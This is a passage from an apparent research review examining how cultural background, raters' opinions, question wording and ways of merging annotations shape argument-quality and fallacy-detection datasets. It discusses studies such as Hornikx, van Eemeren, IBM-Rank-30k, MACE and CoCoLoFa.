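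People can also give similar ratings for different reasons. The researchers asked some participants to explain their scores. Of the explanations they could classify, 33% in Spain concerned politeness, compared with 11% in the Netherlands. For conversations between friends or family, the Spanish participants mentioned politeness 29 times and the quality of the argument 28 times. The researchers had expected such a difference after asking 20 Dutch people and 20 Spaniards what a typical compatriot would do in seven awkward situations, such as when a tired host wants a dinner guest to leave. The Dutch chose speaking openly in 84 of their 140 answers, and the Spaniards in 4 of theirs. Raters might therefore give an insult a low score for bad manners in one country and for bad reasoning in another, and nobody could tell which from the scores alone.

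The setting also mattered in some countries. Dutch participants judged personal attacks more harshly in scientific discussions (3.22) than in domestic ones (4.09). English, German and Indonesian participants' judgments did not differ significantly between settings, while Spanish participants were most lenient towards attacks in politics.

These results are good evidence that people in several countries dislike blatant personal attacks in argument. But they are averages, and van Eemeren and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores varied widely, so many participants disagreed with the average judgment of a given fallacy. De Angelis points out in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* that such data can show whether ordinary arguers agree with a rule, but not whether the rule helps to resolve disagreements.

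### Dutch and French responses to evidence

Hornikx (2006), in *Cultural Differences in the Persuasiveness of Normatively Strong and Normatively Weak Expert Evidence*, asked 300 Dutch and 300 French students to rate how probable they found claims such as that waiters who repeat orders word for word get bigger tips. Different students saw the same claim with different evidence or none, so Hornikx could measure how much each piece of evidence raised the ratings.

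Expert evidence was strong if it came from a professor who worked in the relevant field and weak if it came from a professor who worked in another. A strong piece of statistical evidence might be that an effect occurred in 78% of 314 people, and a weak one that it occurred in 35% of 46.

Hornikx found that strong evidence persuaded the Dutch students more than weak evidence did, whether it came from experts or from statistics. For the French students, there was no significant difference in either case. Weak expert evidence, which came from a professor in an irrelevant field, had about the same effect in both countries, but a professor in a relevant field persuaded the Dutch students more than the French.

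The difference was small. Effect sizes here are η², roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. For the interaction between nationality and the quality of evidence, η² was 0.02 for experts and 0.01 for statistics. The two groups scored similarly on questionnaires about authoritarianism and preference for expert information, so French deference to authority doesn't seem to explain the result. Deference to professors also wouldn't explain why the quality of the statistics made no difference to the French students.

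Hornikx and Hoeken (2007), in *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, report the same pattern among 600 people. The design and numbers match so closely that this is probably the same experiment, not a replication. In another experiment with 600 people, they found that the relative persuasiveness of anecdotes, statistics, causal explanations and expert opinion also differed between the two countries. Hornikx describes similar results from earlier work with Hoeken, in which French participants found expert opinion as persuasive as statistics and more persuasive than causal explanations, while Dutch participants found it less persuasive than statistics and about as persuasive as causal explanations.

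According to *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2018), later studies found that Indian participants were less sensitive than Dutch ones to whether an expert's field was relevant, and that German participants were less sensitive than Dutch ones to the quality of statistics. Dutch participants also made the sharpest distinction between fallacies and sound replies in the experiments on personal attacks. The criteria may fit Dutch habits especially well, since Dutch theorists devised many of them, or the materials may have worked less well after researchers adapted them for other countries.

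### Comparisons between East Asia and the West

*Persuasion and Culture* (Han and Shavitt, 1994) compared advertising in the United States and South Korea. American magazine advertisements more often appealed to personal success and independence, while Korean ones more often appealed to family and harmony. In an experiment in both countries, Americans were persuaded more than Koreans by advertisements that stressed individual benefits, and less by those that stressed benefits to the family or group. The difference between the countries' magazine advertisements was strong for products people buy and use together and much weaker for products they use alone.

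An advertisement gives reasons to want something, so this result is more about values than about standards of inference. In Bench-Capon's model, Americans and Koreans would be audiences that rank values differently.

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, Peng and Nisbett (1999) gave Chinese and American students pairs of arguments for the same conclusion. In each pair, a linear argument derived a contradiction from the opposing view, and a dialectical argument appealed to context and the wider whole. One conclusion was that Aristotle was wrong to think that heavy objects fall faster. The linear argument, taken from Galileo, was that if Aristotle were right, tying a light object to a heavy one should make the heavy one fall both slower and faster. The Chinese students preferred the dialectical arguments more than the American students did.

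If this result holds generally, it is closer to a difference in norms than anything in the advertising study, because both arguments supported the same conclusion. But experiments testing the theory behind it have not replicated well. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) re-examined two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added one of their own. Their Chinese and French participants behaved alike, and they cite earlier failures to replicate. Galileo's argument is also a reductio ad absurdum, a form to which Dutch teenagers gave only modest ratings, so liking such arguments may depend less on being Western than on schooling or practice.

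### Personality and politics within one country

Differences within a country matter as much for preference labels, since many panels come from one country. Researchers have seldom recruited raters in a way that would reveal these differences. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 argument-quality datasets and found only five whose makers had tried to balance or represent particular kinds of people. Two of the five come from studies of how readers' characteristics affect their responses.

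Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured participants' personalities and their opinions on social and political issues. Participants then read either neutral summaries of an issue or exchanges from online debates, some mainly factual and some mainly emotional, and gave their opinions again. Emotional arguments changed the minds of conscientious, open and agreeable people more than they changed other people's. Two panels from the same town could therefore rank an emotional and a factual argument differently if one panel had more agreeable people.

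In *Challenge or Empower* (2018), El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues asked liberal and conservative readers whether each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials had challenged their view, strengthened it or had no effect. Liberals and conservatives disagreed significantly about the effects, and only about 1% of the editorials changed anyone's position.

Like Ann and Ben, liberal and conservative readers could share a norm and still give different answers, because an editorial in favour of gun control, however good, can't challenge someone who already favours gun control. This result is therefore not evidence that the two groups have different standards of reasoning. Lukin and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way because it concerns the style of the argument, though they too measured changes of mind and not judgments of quality.

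### Judging arguments for welcome conclusions

People's opinions still influence their judgments when they are asked how reasonable an argument is. Van Eemeren and colleagues at first found no such influence among 60 Dutch secondary-school students, apparently because the students didn't care about the topics. They then asked 97 students how much they cared about each of 100 topics, and wrote new dialogues about the 48 that mattered most. Another 85 students judged how reasonable the replies in these dialogues were and, three months later, said how much they agreed with the views the replies attacked. The more students agreed with a view, the less reasonable they tended to find an attack on it (average correlation −0.42), and this relationship was statistically significant in 39 of the 48 dialogues.

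In one dialogue, a politician says that larger classes do no harm in primary schools. The other speaker replies that the politician has to say that because the party is planning cuts to education. This is an indirect attack, since the party's plans don't settle whether larger classes do harm. Of the 85 students who rated how reasonable the reply was, the 61 who disagreed with the politician gave it an average of 5.15, while those who agreed gave it 3.50. If the other 24 students all agreed, the average for the whole group was about 4.7, on the reasonable side of the scale. With the proportions reversed, the average would be just under 4, on the unreasonable side.

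Despite this bias, students still rated sound replies higher than fallacies on these topics, with averages of 4.82 and 3.96. Among the three attacks, they still rated direct attacks lowest and tu quoque highest. But the gap between supporters and opponents over class sizes was 1.65 points, almost twice the average gap between fallacies and sound replies. The researchers chose this example, so its gap may be larger than usual.

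Van Eemeren and colleagues also describe older experiments that found the same tendency. In 1964, Norman Feather asked people to judge whether arguments about religion were logically valid, and measured their attitudes to religion a week later. Religious participants tended to accept invalid arguments with pro-religious conclusions and to reject valid ones with anti-religious conclusions. Participants hostile to religion did the reverse, to a lesser extent. Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on anyone's religion, so these participants were making errors, not applying a different standard.

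The case of class sizes is less clear. Someone with good reason to think that larger classes do harm also has more reason to suspect that the politician has a motive for denying it. That could make the suspicion more plausible, but the suspicion still wouldn't answer the politician's claim. Students may have confused a plausible suspicion with an answer. In either case, a panel that leans heavily to one side of an issue will tend to produce labels that favor that side, even when it is rating how reasonable arguments are.

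### Reasonableness and persuasion

The distinction between acceptance and acceptability could reconcile these findings, since people might agree on what counts as good evidence but differ in how much it persuades them. Hornikx's data partly support this. At the end of the questionnaire, he asked the students whether they would rather prove that an effect is general with a finding that it occurs in 35% of 46 people or in 78% of 314. The French students preferred the larger sample, even though the better statistics had not persuaded them more. On a scale where 3 was neutral and 5 was the strongest preference for the larger sample, they averaged 3.71, and the Dutch students averaged 4.39.

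The same was true of experts. French students rated the expertise of the relevant professors at 3.02 out of 5 and that of the irrelevant ones at 2.61, while the Dutch averages were 3.30 and 2.33. Both groups put the evidence in the same order when asked about its quality, but the French saw much less difference between strong and weak evidence. The change of question explains why the French looked indifferent to quality in only one part of the study, but not why they drew weaker distinctions than the Dutch in both parts.

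Hornikx's (2008) *Comparing the Actual and Expected Persuasiveness of Evidence Types* also supports the reconciliation. He asked 174 Dutch and French students to rank four types of evidence by how well they would persuade other people. Both groups put statistics first, followed by experts, causal explanations and anecdotes. Most of the national difference disappeared when people predicted the reactions of others. They may have relied on a shared idea of good evidence, or the format may have mattered, since these students compared all four types side by side, while participants in the persuasion experiments saw one piece of evidence for each claim.

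Karaslaan and colleagues provide a harder test because they asked what someone ought to believe. Their participants were 114 Turkish students and 100 English speakers, most of them probably British, whom they recruited online. In each dialogue, one person cites a source to convince another about a topic such as cloning. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener *should* now be. If groups differ only in what persuades them personally, their ratings should have been similar.

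Turkish and English-speaking participants gave similar ratings to arguments from the most reliable sources, such as a professor in the relevant field. The averages were 6.0 and 5.7 respectively, a difference that was not significant in the standard analysis but was detected in a Bayesian one. For sources of low reliability, such as a couple interviewed on the street, the averages were 2.2 and 3.5, with an η² of about 0.09. Turkish grammar requires speakers to mark on the verb whether they witnessed a past event or learned of it indirectly. Turkish participants found arguments stronger with the direct marker than with the indirect one, while phrases such as "apparently" and "I gather" made no significant difference to the English speakers.

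Karaslaan and colleagues think the two groups applied the same norm but started with different beliefs about how reliable the sources were. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which an argument's force depends on the reliability of its source. It described both groups about equally well, provided that the groups could assign different reliabilities. For the weakest sources, the estimated probability that the source was reliable was 0.24 for the Turkish participants and 0.40 for the English speakers. The Turkish participants might know that street interviews are a poor guide in Turkey, or they might be more cautious than the evidence warrants.

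This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The model had eleven adjustable parameters for each participant's 36 ratings, so a good fit shows only that the ratings are compatible with Bayes' rule. The English speakers were also almost 15 years older on average and took part online for pay, while the Turkish students took part in class, and these factors may account for some of the difference between the groups.

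The two lines of research also used different materials. Van Eemeren and colleagues mostly used clear-cut fallacies on topics chosen not to arouse strong feelings, where one would expect the most agreement. Hornikx varied a professor's field or the size of a sample, details that a reader can easily miss. These experiments don't show how much of the agreement came from asking about reasonableness and how much from using obvious insults. Researchers could find out by giving the same arguments, both blatant and subtle, to people in several countries and asking some of them how reasonable each argument is and others how far it changes their minds. If the national differences on the subtle arguments remained under both questions, the wording of the question would not explain them.

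## How the question, the raters and the merging of answers shape the labels

Dozens of datasets are available for training a model to judge arguments. Their makers asked different questions, recruited different people and merged the answers in different ways. Each of these choices can affect whose standard the labels reflect. The table shows how much the question varies among four of the main datasets.

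| Dataset | Question | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | Which of two arguments is more convincing? | 5 per pair |
| Dagstuhl-ArgQuality | How good is the argument, from 1 to 3, on each of fifteen qualities? | 3 experts per argument; later up to 10 students and 10 crowd workers |
| IBM-Rank-30k | Would you recommend that a friend use the argument as it stands in a speech? | 10 per argument |
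| Webis-ArgQuality-20 | Which of two arguments has the better logical structure, has the better style of speech, or would be more useful in a debate? | 1 per pair for each question |

### The wording of the question

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, built the UKPConvArg1 dataset from judgments on about 16,000 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, so a rater's prior belief in the conclusion was less likely to decide the choice than it was for Ann and Ben. Asking which argument is more convincing still encourages raters to report acceptance, since the obvious way to answer is to notice which one convinces you more.

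The raters' explanations suggest that they often had something closer to acceptability in mind. Habernal and Gurevych asked for reasons without giving guidelines, and later derived 17 kinds of reason from the replies. For 536 of the 736 pairs that Wachsmuth and colleagues examined, one recorded reason was that the preferred argument had more details, facts or examples, or was better reasoned. A logician could accept that reason, although people may choose on other grounds and then offer a respectable explanation.

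In one pair, both arguments were for the view that advancing the common good is better than personal pursuit. Raters preferred the one with a list of people who had changed the world, including Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King, to the one with the claim that it is better to give than to receive. They found the argument with the list more credible and better thought through. All the raters lived in the United States, and readers elsewhere might find the same list less impressive.

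IBM-Rank-30k contains 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Raters had to set aside their own opinion of the topic and answer yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech. This is close to what Govier calls indirect evaluation, because the rater considers whether the argument would serve someone else. But nobody told the raters who would hear the speech, so each had to imagine an audience, much as Perelman's speaker has to imagine the universal audience.

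The words "as it stands" also let raters mark an argument down for language errors. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, an argument for subsidising student loans "for reach excelent education" scored 0.05 out of 1, though it also did little more than repeat its own claim. When three experts scored 100 of the arguments on ten of the Dagstuhl qualities, the best-rated fifth and the worst-rated fifth differed most in global relevance, meaning whether an argument helps to settle the issue (0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 3). Effectiveness came second, at 0.64, so the labels reflect more than persuasive power. The experts did not score credibility or emotional appeal, so this test can't show how much those qualities influenced the raters.

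*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) quotes the question used for an earlier IBM dataset, which asked raters which of two arguments "would have been preferred by most people". Raters had to predict which argument would be more popular, so a rater who thinks that most people fall for bad arguments should pick the one they consider worse. The wording may also lead raters to agree even if they don't share a standard. Hornikx's Dutch and French students, for example, differed less in their predictions of other people's reactions than in their own reactions.

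The fifteen Dagstuhl qualities combine both kinds of standard, as their two definitions of acceptability showed. Four of the definitions refer to a target audience, though none specifies who that is for a post on a public debate site. Raters didn't agree more on the qualities whose definitions mention no audience, as they should have if those definitions led them to apply a shared standard. Among the experts, alpha was 0.37 for cogency, whose definition mentions no audience, and 0.44 for reasonableness, whose definition does. Among crowd workers, it was about 0.1 for both. The comparison is suggestive at best, because cogency may simply be harder to judge.

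Ng and colleagues cut the fifteen scores to four and turned the finer qualities into guiding questions. One question is whether the language makes it easy "for you" to understand the author, and another is whether the target audience would accept the argument, so raters have to answer both for themselves and for other people. The simpler task still seemed to help. The average score from ten crowd workers agreed with the Dagstuhl experts on overall quality at an alpha of 0.55, compared with 0.43 in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues. The two studies used different crowd workers, so the new wording may not explain the whole improvement.

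Gienapp and colleagues built Webis-ArgQuality-20 from 41,859 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, using separate questions about logical structure, style of speech and usefulness in a debate. The question about logical structure encourages raters to apply a standard that doesn't depend on who is listening. Style depends more on the conventions of a language community, and usefulness depends on the opponents and the audience. But the scores on the three questions were correlated, at between 0.55 and 0.63. Gienapp and colleagues take this as a sign of a single underlying quality, and combine the three scores with equal weight into an overall score. Another possibility is that raters relied on the same general impression whichever question they saw. Longer texts scored higher on all three questions. The correlations between length and score were about 0.64, but fell to between 0.28 and 0.37 among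 texts of more than 100 words.

Examples in the instructions can also convey a standard. To illustrate poor logic, Gienapp and colleagues showed raters an argument that society should ban abortion because it violates the sanctity of life. They faulted the argument for not defining "sanctity of life" or saying why it applies to a fetus. A reader who already believes that it does would need less explanation of the second point, and perhaps none. The example therefore taught raters to judge the argument as someone who doesn't share its premise would. The researchers, rather than the raters, chose this standard, which is defensible for a public debate.

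### Who the raters are

Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets from 98 papers. People labelled 85 of them specifically for research, at least in part, while the others used existing signals such as votes on debate sites. English appears in 89 of the 103.

Romberg and colleagues found 45 datasets with no information about the raters' characteristics. The others most often include the raters' education (25 datasets) and age (18). Three include political views and one includes religion. Users can therefore rarely check whether a label reflects the outlook of a particular group.

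Dataset makers most often recruited students or whoever else was available, as they did for 22 datasets. For 18, they chose people whose answers matched those of experts, and for eight they relied on performance in earlier tasks. The makers of three datasets took selection by agreement further and excluded raters who disagreed with their peers. Someone who reads an argument carefully but applies a different standard can fail a test of agreement with experts, just as someone who didn't read it can. Romberg and colleagues object that excluding dissenters treats diversity as an error in itself.

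Only 24 of the 103 datasets come with each rater's individual labels. For 13 of these, the makers had planned to merge the labels and released the individual ones as well. Users of the other 79 see only the merged result, so a middling score might mean that every rater gave the argument a middling score or that half rated it high and half rated it low.

Six of the 24 include personal information about individual raters, such as age, political views or their position on the topic. In one of the six, 40 student volunteers judged 494 arguments, but only one student judged each argument, so nobody can compare two people's reactions to the same text. About 80% of the students voted for left-wing or green parties. Romberg and colleagues warn that a link between background and judgment may be a coincidence when a group has few members.

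### Experts, students and crowd workers on the same arguments

Romberg and colleagues computed alpha on the Dagstuhl arguments for each of the three groups of raters alone and for every combination of the groups. Their figures for overall quality follow.

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.443 |
| Students | 0.233 |
| Crowd workers | 0.140 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.180 |
| Experts and students | 0.126 |
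| Students and crowd workers | 0.083 |
| All three groups | 0.115 |

Alpha for experts and crowd workers together falls between their separate values, as expected if they share a standard. When students are combined with either experts or crowd workers, alpha is lower than for either group alone. This is surprising, because university students seem to have more in common with experts than crowd workers do. Despite their shared education, students and experts evidently don't share a standard, or at least don't use the scale in the same way.

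Experts and crowd workers both rated 538 debate posts in Ng and colleagues' dataset. Agreement on overall quality (alpha) was 0.254 among experts, 0.173 among crowd workers and 0.165 for both together. The combined figure is so close to the crowd's that it is little evidence of a difference in standards, especially since the crowd supplied ten ratings of each post and the experts at most three.

Romberg and colleagues then asked how badly a model trained on one group's labels would predict another's. They assumed a perfect model that reproduced the first group's average score for every argument. They calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between those scores and the second group's averages, in points on the rating scale. They did not train a real model, which would also make its own mistakes.

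The two datasets use different scales, so the last column gives each error for overall quality as a share of the largest possible error. That maximum is 2 points on the Dagstuhl scale, which runs from 1 to 3, and 4 points on Ng and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Groups compared | Scale | Mean absolute error | Share of largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl: experts and students | 1 to 3 | 0.686 | 34% |
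| Dagstuhl: students and crowd workers | 1 to 3 | 0.480 | 24% |
| Dagstuhl: experts and crowd workers | 1 to 3 | 0.430 | 22% |
| Ng and colleagues: experts and crowd workers | 1 to 5 | 0.659 | 16% |

The largest errors in both datasets were for effectiveness, at 0.714 points on the Dagstuhl scale and 0.751 on the other. Romberg and colleagues found that the experts' and crowd workers' average scores roughly rose and fell together, but the students' averages were almost unrelated to either group's. More generous marking can't fully explain the students' results, because their scores would then be higher but would still rise and fall with the other groups'.

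Part of each error comes from the panels being small. If experts and crowd workers shared a standard, and individual scores scattered around the shared value with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of three experts would still differ from the average of ten crowd workers by about 0.3 points. The gap between experts and students is about twice that, but much of the gap between experts and crowd workers could be noise.

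Results from a single pool of raters support this caution. Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten crowd ratings of each argument into two sets of five and compared each set with the experts' ratings. The averaged ratings from one set agreed with the experts on overall quality at an alpha of 0.43, and those from the other at 0.28. On cogency, the alphas were 0.38 and 0.05.

In a second version of the simulation, the imagined model reproduced the whole spread of a group's scores for each argument, not only the average. Romberg and colleagues compared the spreads using the Wasserstein distance. For overall quality, it was 0.158 between experts and students and 0.179 between experts and crowd workers, so students were closer to experts than crowd workers were, whereas the averages had put crowd workers closer. They read this as evidence of systematic patterns of disagreement. The distances are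 hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit for them. They can't be in rating points, because they are smaller than the gaps between the groups' averages, and a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than that gap when both are on the same scale.

All these figures combine raters' errors with legitimate differences of judgment, and Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. Asking the same people to rate the arguments again would reveal careless mistakes but not lasting misunderstandings. Chew and colleagues' test, in which raters judge one another's reasons, could reveal both. A rater who had missed the irony in the post about censorship would probably reject the low score after reading the other reasons, while one who saw the irony and thinks it weakens an argument would stand by the score. Researchers could also divide each group at random into two panels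 and measure the gap between them. Only the part of the gap between groups that exceeds the gap between panels would need another explanation.

### Majority votes and averages

Majority vote gives each item the label that most raters chose. Before collecting any quality judgments, Gienapp and colleagues had five crowd workers decide whether each of 1,610 texts contained an argument, and the majority rejected 339. Suppose 40% of a large pool of raters consistently apply one standard to a yes-or-no question and the other 60% apply another. Wherever the two standards conflict, the minority's standard has no effect on the majority-vote label, but a simple average would show the split as a score of 0.4 or 0.6.

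Averaging also involves choices. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, averaged the experts' scores and the crowd's scores separately, then took the midpoint as a mixed score. With three experts and ten crowd workers, each expert has a sixth of the total influence and each crowd worker a twentieth. If only one expert rated the text, that expert counts as much as the ten crowd workers together. The mixed score thus depends on a decision about how much weight to give expertise, and the ratings don't determine what that weight should be.

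### Weighting raters by agreement

The IBM researchers wanted unreliable raters to count for less. They computed Cohen's kappa between each rater and every other rater who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments, and used the average as the rater's weight. Raters with fewer than five such partners received no weight. An argument's score is then:

score = total weight of the raters who said yes / total weight of all its raters

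This works well if people disagree because some of them are careless. But it treats a consistent rater with an unusual standard like a careless one. Suppose six people judge 100 arguments and each recommends half of them, so any two would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. Five look for arguments that would move an audience, and any two of them agree on 80. The sixth, Ruth, recommends an argument only if it gives evidence for its conclusion, and she agrees with each of the others on 60.

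- Kappa between any two of the five is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.
- Kappa between Ruth and any of the others is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.
- Each of the five has a weight of (4 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.52.
- Ruth has a weight of 0.2.

The six weights add up to 2.8, so Ruth has 7% of the influence, whereas equal votes would give her 17%. Giving the same 100 answers every month for a year would not raise her weight, because the weight depends only on agreement with other people. Someone who shared the majority's standard but tossed a coin for two-thirds of the arguments would also agree with each of the others on about 60 of the 100, and would get the same weight as Ruth.

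Ruth's weight is low because of who else was recruited. If the panel had contained five people like her and one who cared about moving an audience, with the same rates of agreement, that person would have had the 0.2 weight. In IBM's project, some people like Ruth may never have joined the panel, because the researchers selected raters who had agreed well with others on earlier tasks.

### The MACE model

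MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, estimates the labels and the raters' reliability together, without being given any correct answers. It assumes that every item has one true label, and that a rater either reports it or guesses. The program starts with provisional labels, works out how reliable each rater would be if those labels were right, uses those reliabilities to revise the labels, and repeats until the results settle.

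Given the rates of agreement in Ruth's panel, and guesses split evenly between yes and no, such a model would estimate that each of the five gives the true label about 89% of the time and Ruth about 63%. A yes from one of the five then multiplies the odds that the true label is "yes" by 0.89 / 0.11, or about 7.9, and a no divides them by 7.9. Ruth's vote multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.7. If three of the five say yes while the other two and Ruth say no, the odds are about 7.9 / 1.7 ≈ 4.6, a probability of 0.82.

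| Votes | Simple average | Weighted average | MACE-style probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes, Ruth no | 0.83 | 0.93 | Above 0.999 |
| Three yes, two and Ruth no | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Five no, Ruth yes | 0.17 | 0.07 | Below 0.001 |

MACE has turned an even split into a fairly confident "yes" because it treats Ruth's judgments as a mixture of truth and guesswork, although in the example she never guesses. It cannot represent two raters who apply different standards correctly. In the IBM data, too, MACE scores cluster near 0 and 1, while weighted averages come close to these values only when nearly everyone agrees.

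The IBM researchers tested the methods on 850 pairs of arguments that MACE and the weighted average ranked in opposite orders. Seven people judged which argument in each pair was better, and the researchers dropped the 27% of pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agreed. The judges' choices matched MACE's ranking on 55% of the remaining pairs. In similar tests of each method against the simple average, their choices matched MACE's ranking on 61% of pairs and the weighted average's on 59%.

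These results give some reason to prefer weighting if the aim is to predict the majority's view. They don't show that weighting brings labels closer to a universal standard, because the judges came from the same selected group of raters. A method that gave Ruth more influence would have lost points whenever she disagreed with that group. The test also dropped pairs on which the judges disagreed, which removed many of the cases where a difference in standards would have shown.

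Neither method of merging crowd ratings consistently produces better agreement with experts. Wachsmuth and colleagues used both methods to merge the ten crowd ratings of each Dagstuhl argument. For overall quality, agreement with the experts was the same under both, at an alpha of 0.43. MACE raised agreement on effectiveness from 0.13 to 0.31 but lowered it on appropriateness of style from 0.54 to 0.26.

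### Cycles and rankings

Another problem is that comparisons between pairs may not fit into a ranking. Suppose three raters rank arguments A, B and C as follows.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters rank arguments A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences run in a circle even though each rater is consistent. A researcher can break the circle by deleting one of the three majority preferences. Deleting "C beats A" leaves the first rater's ranking, and deleting one of the other two leaves the second or third rater's. In this case, a researcher who deletes a preference to clean the data is also choosing which rater's standard to keep.

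Habernal and Gurevych investigated whether "more convincing" behaves like a ranking, and used the properties of a ranking to clean their labels. According to Gienapp and colleagues, Habernal and Gurevych removed cycles and then scored the arguments with PageRank, an algorithm devised for web pages. Gienapp and colleagues object that there was no prior evidence that arguments can be ranked in this way. Some cycles surely come from careless answers, and removing those does no harm. But we can't tell from the merged labels alone which cycles come from carelessness and which come from raters having different standards.

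Gienapp and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model instead, which tolerates cycles. It gives each argument a positive score p, chosen so that the predicted results fit the observed comparisons as closely as possible:

probability that A beats B = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, A should win 75% of the time. That could mean every rater leans slightly towards A, or that three-quarters of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. Equal scores can also be misleading. In the example with three raters, all three arguments receive the same score, which could suggest that no rater has a preference, even though they all do.

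Telling these cases apart requires several judgments of the same pair and a record of who made them. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, only one person judged each pair on each question, and the files that the research group Webis (2020) released show whether A won, B won or they tied, but not who made the judgment.

Gienapp and colleagues had a practical reason for using one rater per pair. They tested their method on 20 topics from Habernal and Gurevych's data, where five people had judged every pair. When they used only 7% of the judgments, with one judgment for each sampled pair, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with those from the full data. With 14%, the correlation was 0.92. They concluded that money is better spent on comparing more pairs than on more raters for each pair. This is good advice for estimating the pool's merged ranking cheaply, but poor for finding out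 whether the raters share one ranking.

### Effects on the trained model

Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, provide evidence that the choice of merging method affects a model's scores. They rebuilt the argument-quality model that IBM trained on IBM-Rank-30k, once with the weighted averages and once with the MACE scores. Both versions learned from the same arguments and raters' answers. They then compared both versions with IBM's own model on 1,133 sentences from texts on debate sites.

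The version trained on weighted averages mostly gave scores close to those of IBM's model, and Zelch and colleagues think IBM used weighted averages too. The version trained on MACE scores gave a lower score to every sentence but one, by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores still correlated with IBM's at 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the other version, so the two methods differed more in how high they scored the sentences than in how they ranked them. The difference would often not matter to a developer who uses the scores only to pick the better of two arguments. But a developer who keeps every argument that scores above 0.5 would keep far fewer with the MACE version, even though the same people had answered the same question.

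## Why raters disagree about fallacies

Experts who label fallacies often disagree, sometimes about whether a text contains a fallacy at all, even though fallacy labels seem the most likely to reflect a universal standard. Two careful people can prefer different arguments because they start from different beliefs or values, but a fallacy is an error and should count as one whoever is judging. Whether the experts' disagreement is evidence against a universal standard depends on why they disagree.

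### What counts as a fallacy

*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) gives the traditional definition of a fallacy as reasoning that seems valid but is not. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 book *Fallacies* revived the subject, complained that textbooks had handed down this definition and a stock list of examples without a real theory behind them.

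The definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't fits the textbook examples badly. Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. "Coffee keeps people awake because coffee keeps people awake" passes that test, yet textbooks list it as begging the question. Most everyday reasoning fails the test but can still be reasonable. For example, a forecast of rain doesn't guarantee rain, but it is a good reason to take an umbrella. Whether an argument seems valid also depends on the audience, since one that fools a beginner may not fool a logician.

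The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton offered an alternative, which *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) applies in practice. Walton described common patterns of inference, called schemes, and gave each a set of critical questions. For an appeal to expert opinion, the questions are whether the person cited is a genuine expert, is an expert in the relevant field, and is speaking within their competence. An argument about the climate that cites a climatologist passes, but the same argument is a fallacy if it cites a talk-show host, who is not a genuine expert. Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian account similarly allows arguments of the same form to be weak or strong.

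If Walton is right, raters can't recognise a fallacy from its form alone. They also need to know something about the world, such as who the expert is. Two raters may therefore ask the same questions and reach different verdicts because one of them knows more.

### Textbook examples and assigned fallacies

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released LOGIC, a widely used dataset, in 2022. According to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), it contains 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy from teaching websites such as Quizizz and study.com. Teaching examples usually illustrate one fault clearly, so people should find them fairly easy to classify. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), three raters judged arguments based on LOGIC, and agreed more about the fallacy than about the emotion. But LOGIC has no sound arguments, so it can't show how often people see a fallacy where there is none.

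Its categories are also loosely defined. *Beyond Logical Forms* notes that the class "intentional fallacy" includes shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) left out that class and two others when it sorted the examples into broader groups, because it was mostly unclear where they belonged.

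Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) built the *CoCoLoFa* dataset by having people write fallacies, so they didn't need to find them. They showed news articles to 143 crowd workers and asked for comments that either committed an assigned fallacy or contained none. GPT-4 suggested improvements, though workers followed its suggestions completely in only 3% of comments. The dataset has 7,706 comments on 648 articles. Each label records what the writer was asked to do, not how a reader judged the comment.

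To check the labels, two linguists with doctorates and at least 20 years' experience in rhetoric or translation judged all 237 comments on 20 of the articles. The table shows how well they agreed with each other on whether each label applied.

| Label | Cohen's kappa between the linguists |
|---|---|
| Appeal to worse problems | 0.74 |
| Slippery slope | 0.68 |
| Appeal to majority | 0.63 |
| Appeal to tradition | 0.56 |
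| Appeal to authority | 0.46 |
| Appeal to nature | 0.43 |
| No fallacy | 0.28 |
| False dilemma | 0.27 |
| Hasty generalization | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.47 |

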